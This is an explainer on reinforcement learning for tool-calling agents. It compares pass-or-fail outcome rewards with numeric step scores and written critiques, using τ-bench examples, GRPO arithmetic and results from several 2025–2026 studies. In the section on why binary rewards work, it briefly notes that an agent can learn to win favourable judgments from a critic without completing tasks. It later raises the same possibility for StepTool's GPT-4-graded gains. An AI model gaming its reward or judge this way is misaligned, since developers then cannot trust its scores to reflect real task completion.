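# End-of-task rewards and written step-by-step feedback for training tool-calling agents

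## How tool-calling agents are trained and what feedback they can receive

A tool-calling agent is a language model that can operate software, such as a search engine, a code interpreter or a shop's order database. These agents now write code, browse the web and answer customers. A model that has only learned to continue text does these jobs unreliably, so developers train it further by giving it many tasks, judging its attempts, and using those judgments to adjust its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour).

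A judgment can be as little as one bit per attempt, recording whether the agent completed the task. It can also be a set of written comments, usually from another language model, on what the agent did wrong and where. Researchers have reported gains from using written comments instead of the single bit, but they have also reported agents that performed worse.

### The agent loop

A program turns a language model into an agent by calling it in a loop. The program gives the model the conversation so far and a list of available tools, and the model writes either an ordinary message or a tool call, which is a function name with arguments. If the model writes a tool call, the program executes it, appends the result to the conversation and calls the model again. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) shows this loop in eight lines of Python. In customer service, the ordinary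 messages go to a customer, whose reply is added to the conversation.

A *step* is one action by the agent, either a tool call or a message to the user. A *run* is a complete attempt at a task, from the first message to the final state. The model being trained is called the *policy* because it assigns a probability to every possible next action given the history. Many agents also write out a thought before each action. This thought influences what the model does next but doesn't change the database.

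Agent runs typically last from 10 to more than 100 turns, according to *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field up to July 2026. The survey cites one software-engineering setup that averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word). Customer-service runs are usually at the short end of the range. *Rollout-Time Intervention* (2026), for example, caps them at 30 turns.

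### How τ-bench decides that a run succeeded

Much of the evidence on this subject comes from one family of simulated customer-service tasks. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) gives an agent a set of tools and a written policy for a shop or an airline, and uses a second language model to play the customer. Each task is annotated with the state the database should be in once the agent has handled the request correctly.

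When the conversation ends, a program compares the actual database with the target. The run scores 1 if the two match and the agent has given the customer any information the task requires, and 0 otherwise. This single end-of-run score is the *outcome reward*. It doesn't depend on the steps the agent took to reach the result, so a clumsy conversation that leaves the database right scores the same as an elegant one. A run with nineteen good steps and one bad write to the database usually scores the same as a run that went badly from the start.

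*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telecom domain in which the customer also has tools, for instance to switch off airplane mode on a simulated phone. It also expanded the available checks, which can now test a condition on the final state (such as whether the phone's service is connected), look for particular actions in the run, or apply a plain-language criterion to the conversation. Each task uses a subset of these checks, and the telecom tasks use only final-state conditions.

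The pass/fail score can be wrong. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider* (2026) notes that small ambiguities in a rule or a target can change whether a run passes. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page for the original airline tasks lists 24 of the 50 as having known problems, such as incorrect answer keys and contradictions in the policy. *SABER* (2025) reports results on a corrected version called τ-Bench Verified, and *MAD-OPD* (2026) uses a release of τ²-bench with more than 75 fixes to airline and retail tasks. The simulated customer also makes mistakes. Barres and colleagues measured customer error rates of 40% in retail and 16% in telecom, with critical error rates of 12% and 6%. An agent can therefore score 0 because of the customer's mistake, and a training signal based on the same check inherits that noise.

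Success on one attempt is also a poor guide to whether a shop could rely on the agent. Yao and colleagues proposed pass^k (read "pass hat k") for this, the probability that k separate attempts at the same task *all* succeed. If an agent makes n attempts at a task and c of them succeed, the estimate is

$$\text{pass}^k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\left[\binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right]$$

where the outer average runs over tasks. An agent that succeeds on three attempts out of four has a pass^1 of 0.75 on that task, a pass^2 of 0.5 and a pass^4 of 0. The similarly named pass@k asks whether *at least one* of k attempts succeeds, so on the same four attempts pass@2 is already 1.

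The difference matters when two agents have the same average success rate. Suppose both succeed 75% of the time. An agent with a 75% chance on every task has a pass^4 of about 0.32, while one that always solves three quarters of the tasks and never solves the rest has a pass^4 of 0.75. *Rollout-Time Intervention*, from October 2026, reports both measures for k from 1 to 4. Training on the outcome reward directly maximizes the average success rate, which is pass^1, so any gain in pass^4 is indirect.

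### A couple of exchanges

Yao and colleagues include a full transcript in which a retail customer wants "a couple of exchanges". *Natural Language Actor-Critic* (Hong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) discusses a nearly identical case and describes resolving only part of a complex request as one of the most common ways to fail on τ-bench. A simplified version of this case is a good test of any training signal.

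The customer asks for two exchanges. The agent looks up the account, opens the order, finds a replacement for the first item, gets the customer's agreement and successfully calls the tool that modifies the order. The customer then names the second item, which is in the same order. The second call fails because the shop's rules allow the modifying tool only once per order. The whole run scores 0 because the final database contains only one of the two changes in the target.

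The agent did nearly everything right, but it called the modifying tool before it had collected both items. Nothing looked wrong at the time because the tool returned a success message and the customer was content. The visible error came several steps later. Working out which steps caused a run to succeed or fail is the problem of *credit assignment*, and the final reward of 0 doesn't identify which step caused this failure.

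### From a reward to a change of weights

The standard way to train on a reward is a policy gradient. Let the policy attempt a task, see how well it did, then make the actions it took more probable if the result was good and less probable if it was bad. As a formula, in the notation Lambert uses:

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \sum_t A_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here θ stands for the weights, s_t for the history at step t, a_t for the action taken, and π_θ(a_t | s_t) for the probability the policy gave that action. The gradient term is the direction in which to move the weights to make the action more likely. A_t is the *advantage*, which measures how much better or worse the action turned out than some baseline. The update encourages the action if A_t is positive and discourages it if A_t is negative, and the larger the magnitude of A_t, the stronger the effect.

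The formula contains no model of the shop or the customer. The probability of a run is the product of the probabilities of the policy's choices and the environment's responses. Only the policy's terms depend on θ, so the environment's terms drop out of the gradient. Similarly, trainers normally mask tool results out of the calculation, because the model didn't write that text and shouldn't learn to predict it.

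When rewards are 0 or 1, a policy trained without a baseline learns nothing from failed runs, because their gradients are multiplied by zero. Subtracting an average reward as the baseline makes the values for failed runs negative, so the policy can learn from them. Lambert shows that a baseline that depends only on the history, and not on the action, reduces noise in the update without changing its expected value.

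Where does the baseline come from? Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older method, trains an additional copy of the language model to predict the eventual reward from each point in the text. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical problems, does without that extra model. It samples a group of runs of the same task and compares each run's reward r_i with the group's average:

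$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

G is the number of runs in the group and std is the standard deviation of their rewards. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) applies the formula to answers that a verifier marks right or wrong, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) applies it to runs that contain tool calls. Practical versions add a clip, which stops an action from contributing to the update once its probability has moved far enough in the intended direction.

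Suppose an agent attempts the exchange task four times. In three runs it modifies the order too early and scores 0. In the fourth it happens to ask whether the customer wants to change anything else, puts both items into one call and scores 1. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the successful run gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about +1.73, and each failed run gets about −0.58. Code that uses the sample standard deviation gives +1.5 and −0.5 instead. If all four runs had failed, every advantage would have been zero and the group would have produced no reward-driven update.

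GRPO in this form gives every token in a run the same advantage. In each failed run, the correct account lookup gets the same −0.58 as the premature modification. Zhang gives the example of a wrong tool call at turn 3 that gets the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it. Comparing runs partly corrects this. If all four runs begin with an identical lookup, its one advantage of +1.73 and three of −0.58 roughly cancel, and the net effect falls on the places where the runs differ. But runs also differ in ways unrelated to success, such as phrasing or the order of two harmless lookups, and a single group of four runs is too small to separate those differences from the question that made the fourth run succeed.

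### When feedback arrives and what form it takes

The obvious remedy is feedback on individual steps, and much recent work proposes written feedback on individual steps. That phrase bundles two changes. Feedback can come once, for the run as a whole, or separately for each step. Independently of that, it can be a number or a text. The exchange task gives an example for each combination:

| | Number | Text |
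|---|---|---|
| **Once, for the whole run** | 0, because the database lacks the second exchange | "The agent never exchanged the second item. It should collect every item before it modifies the order." |
| **For each step** | +1 for the account lookup, −1 for the first modifying call | On the first modifying call: "This uses up the order's only modification, and the customer mentioned more than one exchange." |

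The top left cell is the τ-bench reward. Below it are *step scores*, which often come from a process reward model, a model that rates intermediate steps. Researchers train these models on human annotations or on estimates of how likely a run is to succeed from a given point. The right-hand column contains *critiques*, and a model that writes critiques or assigns step scores is a *critic*. Some critics judge each step as it happens, while others read the finished run and comment on its steps using *hindsight information*, such as the error message from the second call. Both belong in the bottom row because the feedback is about individual steps, even when it comes after the run.

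Hong and colleagues built a critic for the bottom right cell. In their version of the exchange case, it predicts before the first modification that a later one "will fail as it is no longer modifiable", and judges the action suboptimal for that reason. The same language model then reads the critique and replaces the tool call with a question to the customer. (Under τ-bench's rules the prediction holds only if the second item is in the same order, so even this showcase critique depends on a detail that the critic has to get right.)

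They argue for text because a single number compresses many ways of failing into one value and gives little guidance on what to do instead. That seems right for this example. A score of −1 on the modifying call would make the call less likely, but the policy would still have to find the better action by sampling, whereas the critique points towards it. The argument is less obviously right in general, since "Bad step" is text and contains no more information than a −1, and a confidently worded critique with the wrong fix can do damage that a number can't. A number can also be used directly in the policy-gradient formula, while a critique needs a further procedure to turn it into a weight update.

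Written feedback for language models predates most of this training work. *Reflexion* (Shinn et al., 2023) had an agent reflect in writing on a failed attempt and read the reflection before trying again, which puts it in the top right cell. *Self-Refine* (Madaan et al., 2023) had a model criticize and revise its own output. Both methods put the critique into the prompt and changed no weights, so an agent was no better than before without the critique in its prompt. Hong and colleagues object that this sort of self-correction relies on being able to undo earlier actions. In a shop's real order system, an agent that has used up the only modification can't try again. Training avoids this problem because the agent can make its mistakes in a simulator and retain what it learns in its weights.

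The usual experiment compares outcome reward (the top left cell of the table) with written critiques of steps (the bottom right). If the critiques produce better results, the cause may be that feedback came at every step, that it came in words, or both. Hong and colleagues' results are hard to interpret for this reason. On retail tasks, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached a success rate of 0.32 when trained with GRPO on the outcome reward and 0.42 with their critique method. QwQ-32B reached 0.49 with GRPO, 0.52 with PPO, which also used the outcome reward, and 0.56 with the critique method. The update procedure differed as well as the timing and form of feedback, since the critique method trains the policy to imitate the revised action and uses no policy gradient.

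One ablation by Hong and colleagues nearly separates the effect of the feedback's wording from that of its timing. It keeps the written evaluation of each step but uses it only to rank four sampled actions by how positive the text is, then trains the policy on the top-ranked action, so the text works much like a step score. Retail success fell from 0.42 to 0.29 for the smaller model, below plain GRPO, and from 0.56 to 0.51 for the larger one. The wording therefore probably contributed something beyond the timing, especially for the smaller model. However, choosing among four sampled actions also explores less than writing a new one, and Hong and colleagues attribute the shortfall to exploration.

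## How much a pass-or-fail reward teaches a multi-step agent

Hong and colleagues compared their critiques with GRPO on the outcome reward, a baseline that is much harder to beat on some tasks than on others. The end-of-run score is sometimes all an agent needs, but in other cases most runs never change the model's weights. A developer can find out which is true by doing some arithmetic on logged runs before building a critic.

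### At most one bit per run

A result that can only be pass or fail carries at most one bit of information, and less if it was predictable. If a run succeeds with probability p, the average information in bits is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

The average information in a pass-or-fail reward is 1 bit per run when the probability of success, p, is 0.5, and it falls towards 0 as p approaches 0 or 1. When 5% of runs succeed, the average is about 0.29 bits. A failure, which happens in 19 out of 20 runs, gives only 0.07 bits, while a success gives 4.3.

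Identifying one faulty step out of sixteen takes four bits of information. At 0.29 bits per run, a trainer would need at least 14 runs to collect that much, even if all of the information were about which step was faulty. In practice much of it isn't, because the pass-or-fail result also reflects the simulated customer's mistakes and luck.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) contrasts pass-or-fail rewards with pretraining, where every token contributes to the loss. A reinforcement-learning run can be hundreds of thousands of tokens long and yield one number. Another essay, *bits per sample*, writes learning per unit of compute as samples per unit of compute times bits per sample, and argues that bits per sample are far lower for reinforcement learning through most of training. Some people infer that such training can only bring out behaviour the base model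 already has. That may be less of a handicap than it sounds, because an agent that sometimes asks "anything else?" before it modifies an order needs very few bits to learn to ask every time.

Successes become rarer as runs get longer. If a run needs all n of its steps to go right, and each does so independently with probability q, the run succeeds with probability qⁿ. A twenty-step run succeeds 36% of the time if each step is 95% reliable, and only 12% of the time at 90%. Small improvements also compound, so raising per-step reliability from 95% to 96% lifts the twenty-step success rate from 36% to 44%. The formula underestimates the success rate of agents that can notice and repair mistakes.

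### Groups that produce no update

A GRPO group gives no update when every run of the task gets the same score. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) calls such tasks zero-variance prompts. With N runs that each succeed with probability p, the chance of such a silent group is

$$p^N + (1-p)^N$$

as Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, point out.

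| Success rate on the task | Bits per run | Silent groups, N = 4 | N = 8 | N = 16 | N = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% or 99% | 0.08 | 96% | 92% | 85% | 72% |
| 5% or 95% | 0.29 | 81% | 66% | 44% | 19% |
| 10% or 90% | 0.47 | 66% | 43% | 19% | 3% |
| 20% or 80% | 0.72 | 41% | 17% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 1.00 | 12.5% | 0.8% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

The formula treats a group of all successes and a group of all failures the same way. *When Every Rollout Fails* (2026) notes that the successes already contain the behaviour the developer wants, while the failures contain nothing to reinforce.

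The success rate in the table is for a single task, and using a benchmark average instead underestimates the share of silent groups. Suppose an agent passes half of all its runs. If it has an even chance on every task, fewer than 1% of its eight-run groups are silent, but if it always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest, every group is silent. It's safer to count silent groups directly in the training logs.

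*SpeechGym* (2026), which trains voice agents on τ²-bench airline tasks, reports that only 16% of groups produced a gradient under the outcome reward. The other 84% were discarded after the agent had finished its conversations, so outcome-only GRPO still trained the agent, but wastefully. On ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, *Selective Rollout* (2026) measured about 40% of groups without a gradient. It also found that if the trainer leaves these groups in the batch, they still count when it averages the loss, so a batch in which half the groups have no gradient gives an update half the size.

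Failed attempts can contain useful information that a pass-or-fail reward doesn't capture. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) examines eight failed attempts at one problem by a model that could run code. Four attempts used up their 8,192 tokens without calling the code interpreter, and a fifth ran out after one failed call. The other three used the interpreter up to the limit of eight turns but settled on a program with a faulty design. These two mistakes need different fixes, but GRPO's update for the group was exactly zero because all eight attempts received the same reward.

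Groups that do produce an update can also provide a weak signal. At a 5% success rate with eight runs per group, 83% of these groups contain exactly one success, which gets an advantage of +2.65, while each failure gets −0.38. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) shows that the update's signal-to-noise ratio rises with the number of successes, and that with a single success, the positive part of the update comes entirely from one run, including its quirks.

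### Correct steps in failed runs

*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the best available figures on how often a run's score fails to match the quality of its steps. It contains 1,000 runs by five models on tasks from τ²-bench, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL, a benchmark of multi-step tool use), GAIA (research questions) and HotpotQA (questions that need several lookups). Two annotators independently labelled every agent step in each run as correct (+1), neutral (0) or incorrect (−1), and they agreed on 89.1% of the 8,509 steps. The labels are mainly intended for testing automatic judges.

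| Benchmark | Result of run | Steps per run | Correct | Neutral | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | failed | 15.8 | 47.3% | 4.7% | 48.0% |
| τ²-bench | succeeded | 12.6 | 89.3% | 2.6% | 8.0% |
| BFCL | failed | 9.6 | 64.3% | 3.9% | 31.9% |
| BFCL | succeeded | 11.5 | 91.8% | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| GAIA | failed | 7.8 | 27.1% | 10.2% | 62.6% |
| GAIA | succeeded | 4.0 | 80.9% | 6.7% | 12.4% |
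| HotpotQA | failed | 5.2 | 25.5% | 9.9% | 64.6% |
| HotpotQA | succeeded | 2.7 | 82.3% | 3.7% | 14.0% |

On the two benchmarks closest to customer service, about half to two thirds of the steps that GRPO discourages in failed runs are ones that people judged correct. The opposite error, encouraging an incorrect step, is much rarer, at 8.0% and 3.8% of the steps in successful runs.

These shares depend on a labelling rule. Once a step goes wrong, every later step that depends on it also counts as incorrect, until the agent repairs the mistake or moves on to an unrelated subtask. Without the rule, the share of correct steps in failed runs would be at least as high. The shares are also a poor measure of skill. Qwen3-4B, the model with the lowest success rate, had a relatively high share of correct steps because it tended to give up early on hard tasks, before making more errors.

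Agents can keep bad habits after this kind of training. In one training setting in *Not Every User Says It All* (2026), an agent trained with plain GRPO repeated an identical tool call in about 70% of its dialogues. Between 77% and 84% of those dialogues reached the 16-turn limit, compared with 27% to 41% of the others. The agent may have repeated some calls because it was already stuck, so the figures don't prove that misplaced credit caused the repetition.

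### Why the binary reward works anyway

Despite these weaknesses, an outcome reward has the advantage of measuring what the developer wants. If the check is sound, an agent that scores higher completes more tasks. A step score or a critique is only a judgment about what will help, and an agent can become very good at earning favourable judgments without completing any tasks.

The other point is that its credit errors tend to cancel. Write R for the final reward, b for a baseline that depends only on the history, and Q(s_t, a_t) for the probability that the run succeeds once the agent takes action a_t after history s_t. Then

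$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(Q(s_t,a_t)-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\big]$$

On average, in other words, each step gets pushed according to its own effect on success. The luck and mistakes in the rest of the run add noise without tilting the result. (GRPO departs from this a little, because it divides by the standard deviation of the group.)

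By a rough calculation from Fan and colleagues' step labels, a pass-or-fail reward reinforces correct steps and discourages incorrect ones on average. Their average successful τ²-bench run had about 11.3 correct steps and 1.0 incorrect, and their average failed run had about 7.5 correct and 7.6 incorrect. GRPO's advantages sum to zero within a group, so the upward weight on successes equals the downward weight on failures. Per unit of weight, the net effect is to reinforce 3.8 correct steps and discourage 6.6 incorrect ones. This assumes that the averages hold within each group and that every step counts equally.

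Averaging takes many runs, and agent runs are slow and expensive. Suppose asking the customer for all items first would raise success from 30% to 50%. An ordinary significance test would need around 90 runs of each choice to detect the difference reliably. Training doesn't need that much certainty about any single step, but the figure gives a sense of scale.

An agent that trains on its own runs also avoids a problem with interpreting logs. Zhang constructs a case in which a hidden coin determines the logged action and the reward is always 1. The log is consistent with the action either raising or lowering the success rate by half, and no method that sees only the text, the action and the result can tell which is true. When the agent itself samples the action, its choice depends only on the visible history and fresh randomness, so comparing results is legitimate. The same comparison can mislead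 a critic that reads a log of human agents, because they may have known things the log doesn't record.

### What theory can guarantee

The main finding of *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) is that, under certain conditions, outcome feedback is not inherently harder to learn from than feedback on every step.

The learner has a fixed dataset of n independent runs, all collected by one policy π_off. Each run has H steps. Every step has a true reward that depends only on the current state and action, but the learner sees only the total for the run. The learner also has a finite set 𝓡 of candidate step-reward functions, and the true one is in it. The method is to pick the candidate r̂ whose step rewards, added up over each run, best match the observed totals by least squares. With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy π then satisfies

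$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi)-J(\pi)| \;\lesssim\; H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{sa}}(\pi,\pi_{\text{off}})\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}}$$

J(π) is the policy's true expected reward, and J_r̂(π) is its expected reward according to the fitted step scores. The symbol ≲ means "at most, up to a constant factor". C_sa is the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, of how often π reaches the pair to how often π_off did. A developer can then use the fitted scores in any offline algorithm that takes step rewards. This adds one error term of the same form, with C_sa set to its largest value over all the policies the algorithm might return.

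C_sa compares single steps, not whole runs. Say the data come from a policy that chooses between two actions at random in each of 20 steps, and the best policy always chooses the first. If the state is just the step number, the best policy takes each of its actions twice as often as the data policy did, so C_sa is 2. But it produces its complete run 2²⁰ (about a million) times as often. Outcome data need only the first kind of coverage. The proof shows that a candidate mostly can't give one step too much credit and another too little and still get the totals right. Runs that meet in the same state combine different beginnings with different endings, so errors that cancel in one combination show up in another.

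This is the weak spot for language agents, because an agent's state is normally the entire conversation, and two conversations that have diverged never return to the same state. In the example, the final state would then contain the whole run and C_sa would be a million. Jia and colleagues make the same observation about direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse outputs, when it treats each token as an action. A shop's database might serve as a more compact state, though the rules also depend on what the customer has agreed to.

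The factor of H^{3/2} in the error becomes a factor of H³ in the number of runs needed, which is 8,000 for twenty steps, although an upper bound like this may be far from tight. If no run in the data succeeds, the data don't cover the steps that lead to success and the bound gives no guarantee, which is another form of the silent-group problem.

Jia and colleagues conclude that any practical gap between the two kinds of feedback probably comes from the algorithms, not from a lack of information. This seems fair for their setting. GRPO doesn't try to fit step rewards, so another algorithm may be able to assign credit better from the same pass-or-fail data. They also prove that the advantage function of any policy is a valid step reward, meaning that maximizing it leads to the same best policy as maximizing the outcome. Scoring each step by the raw chance of success from that point on does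 not always lead to that policy.

The near-equivalence has limits even in theory. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) study a learner that gathers its own data. Their algorithm for outcome rewards needs only about H times as many runs as a known algorithm for step rewards, again assuming good coverage. But they also construct a family of problems just two steps long, with rewards that depend on d parameters, where the number of runs needed grows as d² with step rewards and exponentially in d with outcome rewards.

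### When outcome training collapses

Plain outcome training can also leave an agent worse than it started. Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It*, trained two small models on 300 multi-turn BFCL questions. The reward was 1 only if the final state and the calls along the way both passed BFCL's checks. These are their average test scores, in percent:

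| Training | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 12.5 |
| GRPO on the binary reward | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Supervised training on BFCL solutions | 16.75 | 20.0 |
| The same, followed by GRPO | 17.25 | 0.0 |
| GRPO interleaved with solutions to failed questions | 20.0 | 23.25 |
| GRPO interleaved with solutions and written reflections | 25.75 | 19.5 |

The models broke down during GRPO as the special tokens that mark the start of a tool call and the end of a turn became increasingly probable. These tokens first appeared in the middle of ordinary sentences. By the end, the 1.5B model produced little except a start-of-call token followed immediately by an end-of-turn token.

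Hao and colleagues argue that the collapsed 1.5B model kept its underlying skill. On another benchmark, it scored 24.75 with a different call format, close to the untrained model's 26.0, but 0 with its usual format, down from 31.6 before training. This is good evidence that the damage was tied to the format, but mostly for simple calls, because every version of the model scored 0 on the multi-turn part of the different-format test.

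Interleaving alternates between GRPO and supervised training. In the simpler version, the supervised data are correct solutions to questions on which every sampled run had failed, because GRPO provides no training signal on those questions. This kept the call structure intact and produced the best result for the larger model. The other version adds reflections that GPT-5-mini wrote about the runs. It did better than solutions alone on the smaller model and worse on the larger one. Adding solutions or hints directly to GRPO's groups, by replacing one of the eight runs with a correct solution or giving two of them a hint, left both models at 1.5% or below.

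But in the unfamiliar call format, the interleaved 1.5B models scored 8.75 and 12.0, less than half the untrained model's score. Much of the gain seems to come from the solutions themselves, since supervised training without reinforcement learning reached 20.0 on the larger model.

It is harder to tell whether the binary reward caused the collapse, because Hao and colleagues didn't run the same experiment with a denser numerical reward. In *Make Sparse Rewards Count*, Zheng, Zhai and colleagues (2026) trained the same 1.5B model with GRPO on a format reward plus partial credit for correct arguments, and it reached 48.5% average accuracy on a newer version of BFCL. But they trained it on single responses and it scored 2.55% on multi-turn tasks, so the comparison is suggestive at best. Results from two small models and 300 questions don't show that larger agents will collapse, but they are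 reason enough for a developer to log the share of malformed calls alongside the reward.

### Getting more from the same reward

Several remedies keep the binary reward and need no critic. The most direct, used in the 2025 training recipe DAPO, is to discard silent groups, in which every run gets the same reward, and sample again until the batch is full. This stops silent runs from diluting the update, but generating them still takes compute. At a 5% success rate and eight runs per group, getting one usable group takes three groups on average. At 1% it takes 13, or just over 100 runs. *Selective Rollout* saves some of that compute by stopping some groups midway. This cut the silent share from about 40% to 28% and training time by 10.7%. Success on 50 unseen tasks rose by 2.5 points, or about one task.

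Larger groups are more likely to provide a learning signal, as the table above shows. Zheng and colleagues compared group sizes on tool calling, keeping the total at 2,048 responses per training step. Models trained with groups of 16 or 32 learned the required format sooner and more reliably than those trained with groups of 4. But larger groups reduce the variety of tasks in each step, because 2,048 responses cover 512 tasks in groups of 4 and only 64 in groups of 32.

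It often makes more sense to change which tasks the agent attempts. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) finds that checkpoints with a larger share of problems on which every run fails also perform worse. This is partly to be expected, since weaker models fail more, but it does suggest that compute is being wasted on those problems. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues for moving tasks at the edge of a model's ability into a range where some runs succeed. By the formula, with eight runs per group, raising a task's success rate from 1% to 20% raises the share of usable groups from 8% to 83%. Starting with easier tasks achieves this only if what the agent learns on them carries over to the harder ones.

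Supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning helps through the same arithmetic. If it raises the reliability of each step from 90% to 95%, the success rate on a twenty-step task rises from 12% to 36%, and the share of eight-run groups that give no learning signal drops from 35% to 3%. In Hao and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning first prevented one model from collapsing, but the other still fell to zero. They attribute that failure to an empty placeholder for the model's reasoning, which was in the reinforcement learning prompts but not in the fine-tuning data.

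### Training only where the choice matters

A group with mixed results can still be useless for training a particular step. *Critical-State RL* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a group in which every usable run had a clean refusal without a tool call at the turn being trained. The rewards still varied between 0 and 1 because of what happened later. Resampling would have kept this group, and the update would have rewarded some refusals and punished others for no reason.

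Their method separates the two sources of variation. Let x be the history before a step, a the action, z a reward measured at or soon after the step, and Q(x, a) the average of z after action a. Then

$$\text{Var}(z\mid x) = \text{Var}_a\,Q(x,a) + \mathbb{E}_a\,\text{Var}(z\mid x,a)$$

The first term is the variation from the choice of action, and the second is the variation from chance afterwards. To estimate them, Chen and colleagues freeze the conversation at a step, sample eight actions, and continue from each one four times. They then train only the step with the largest first term, among steps where the model has room to improve. In the exchange task, the first term would be high just before the first modifying call and close to zero at the account lookup, because almost any sensible lookup leads to the same result.

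They tested this with Gemma-4-26B on two kinds of BFCL task. In one, a tool the agent needs is missing when the user makes the request and becomes available a turn later. In the other, the user leaves out a required argument and supplies it a turn later. Each task has two candidate steps, the response before the missing piece arrives and the response after. Chen and colleagues trained each of them separately:

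| Task | Step trained | Variance due to the action | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing tool | after it arrives (selected) | 0.0267 | 14.0% | 28.3% |
| Missing tool | before it arrives | 0.0103 | 14.0% | 9.5% |
| Missing argument | before it arrives (selected) | 0.0361 | 43.5% | 47.3% |
| Missing argument | after it arrives | 0.0000 | 43.5% | 44.5% |

The measurement identified the better step in both cases, while a fixed rule such as "always train the later response" would have been wrong in one. The missing-tool result is convincing, with a spread of only 1.5 points over four training seeds. The missing-argument gain is small, and the figures for the steps that weren't selected come from single training runs.

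When Chen and colleagues restricted the update to particular turns but kept the reward for the whole run, accuracy on the missing-argument task barely changed. The gains required a reward tied to the step, such as a programmed check that the response contains the tool call that had been impossible before. The method therefore still uses automatic checks and needs no critic, but it replaces the single end-of-run score with a check that someone has to write.

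Training on a single step can also save a lot of compute. With Nemotron-Super-120B, a much larger model, an update on whole runs took 16 to 30 times as much compute as an update on one step. Chen and colleagues trained that model on its response before the missing tool arrives, and accuracy rose by 4.4 points, although the same choice had made Gemma worse. A developer who switches models therefore has to test again which step to train on.

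## Scoring each step with a number

*Critical-State RL* used a check written for one particular step. A more ambitious approach scores every step of every run. Step scores are a simpler alternative to written critiques because they fit directly into the policy-gradient formula.

A trainer can use step scores in two ways. The first is to add them up, which grades each run more finely than pass or fail. Two failed runs can then get different scores, so more groups provide a training signal, but every step in a run still gets the same advantage. The second is to attach each score to its own step. Only this helps with credit assignment, because it lets the advantage vary within a run.

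The scores can come from rules, from a model acting as judge, or from the task's known answer without any judge.

### Rules and reference solutions

The simplest rule compares each tool call with a reference solution. *SpaceTools* (2025) describes a baseline that gives a call 1 if its format, tool name and arguments all match the reference exactly, and 0 otherwise. This takes little compute and doesn't require running the tools, but it gives 0 to any call that solves the task in a different way.

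An early attempt at something richer came from Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *StepTool*. For a run with T steps, the reward at step t is

$$r_t = \begin{cases}\alpha\cdot\text{SuccCalling}_t + \text{Contribution}_t & t<T\\ \text{IsSolved} & t=T\end{cases}$$

In StepTool, SuccCalling is 1 if the tool call worked and 0 if it didn't. Contribution is a rating from 0 to 5 of how much the step helped the final answer, IsSolved is a grade for that answer, and α balances SuccCalling against Contribution. Code checked only the format of the calls. GPT-4 read the whole run and supplied the other judgments, so StepTool already relied heavily on a judge.

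An agent trained this way passed 61.1% of tasks on the largest part of ToolBench, a benchmark whose tasks take one to six tool calls. PPO on the final reward alone reached 50.9%, barely above the supervised model's 50.6%. In an ablation, setting the intermediate rewards to zero lowered the pass rate. However, GPT-4 also graded the test runs, so some of the gain may come from the agent learning what GPT-4 rates highly.

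### A model as judge

In *Process-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Interactive Multimodal Tool-Use Agents*, Tan, Qu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B on about 3,000 synthetic retail tasks modelled on τ-bench, using a method they call TARL (Turn-level Adjudicated Reinforcement Learning). After each run, GPT-4.1 reads the conversation alongside the reference tool calls and scores every step. A correct step gets +1, a minor problem or a by-product of an earlier mistake gets 0, and a major deviation gets −1. GPT-4.1 can give −1 to only one step per run, so it has to pick the decisive mistake.

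If n₊ of the T steps score +1 and n₋ (0 or 1) score −1, the total for the run is

$$R_{\text{total}} = 10R + \frac{5\,n_+}{T} - 5\,n_-$$

where R is the pass-or-fail reward. (The stated factor for ordinary steps is 1/T, but the published total of 15 for a perfect run requires 5/T.) Dividing by T keeps an agent from collecting points by adding steps.

For example, two ten-step attempts at the exchange task can both fail but earn different totals. In one, the agent gets eight steps right, modifies the order too early and then gets the error message, for a total of 4 − 5 = −1. In the other, it cancels the wrong order at the third step and never recovers, for a total of 1 − 5 = −4. A pass-or-fail reward gives both runs 0, but with these totals GRPO can favor the first.

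| Training (τ-bench retail) | pass^1 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6% | 21.7% |
| GRPO on the outcome reward | 51.3% | 27.0% |
| The same, with judge scores | 53.9% | 30.4% |
| The same, with judge scores and maths problems | 57.4% | 33.9% |

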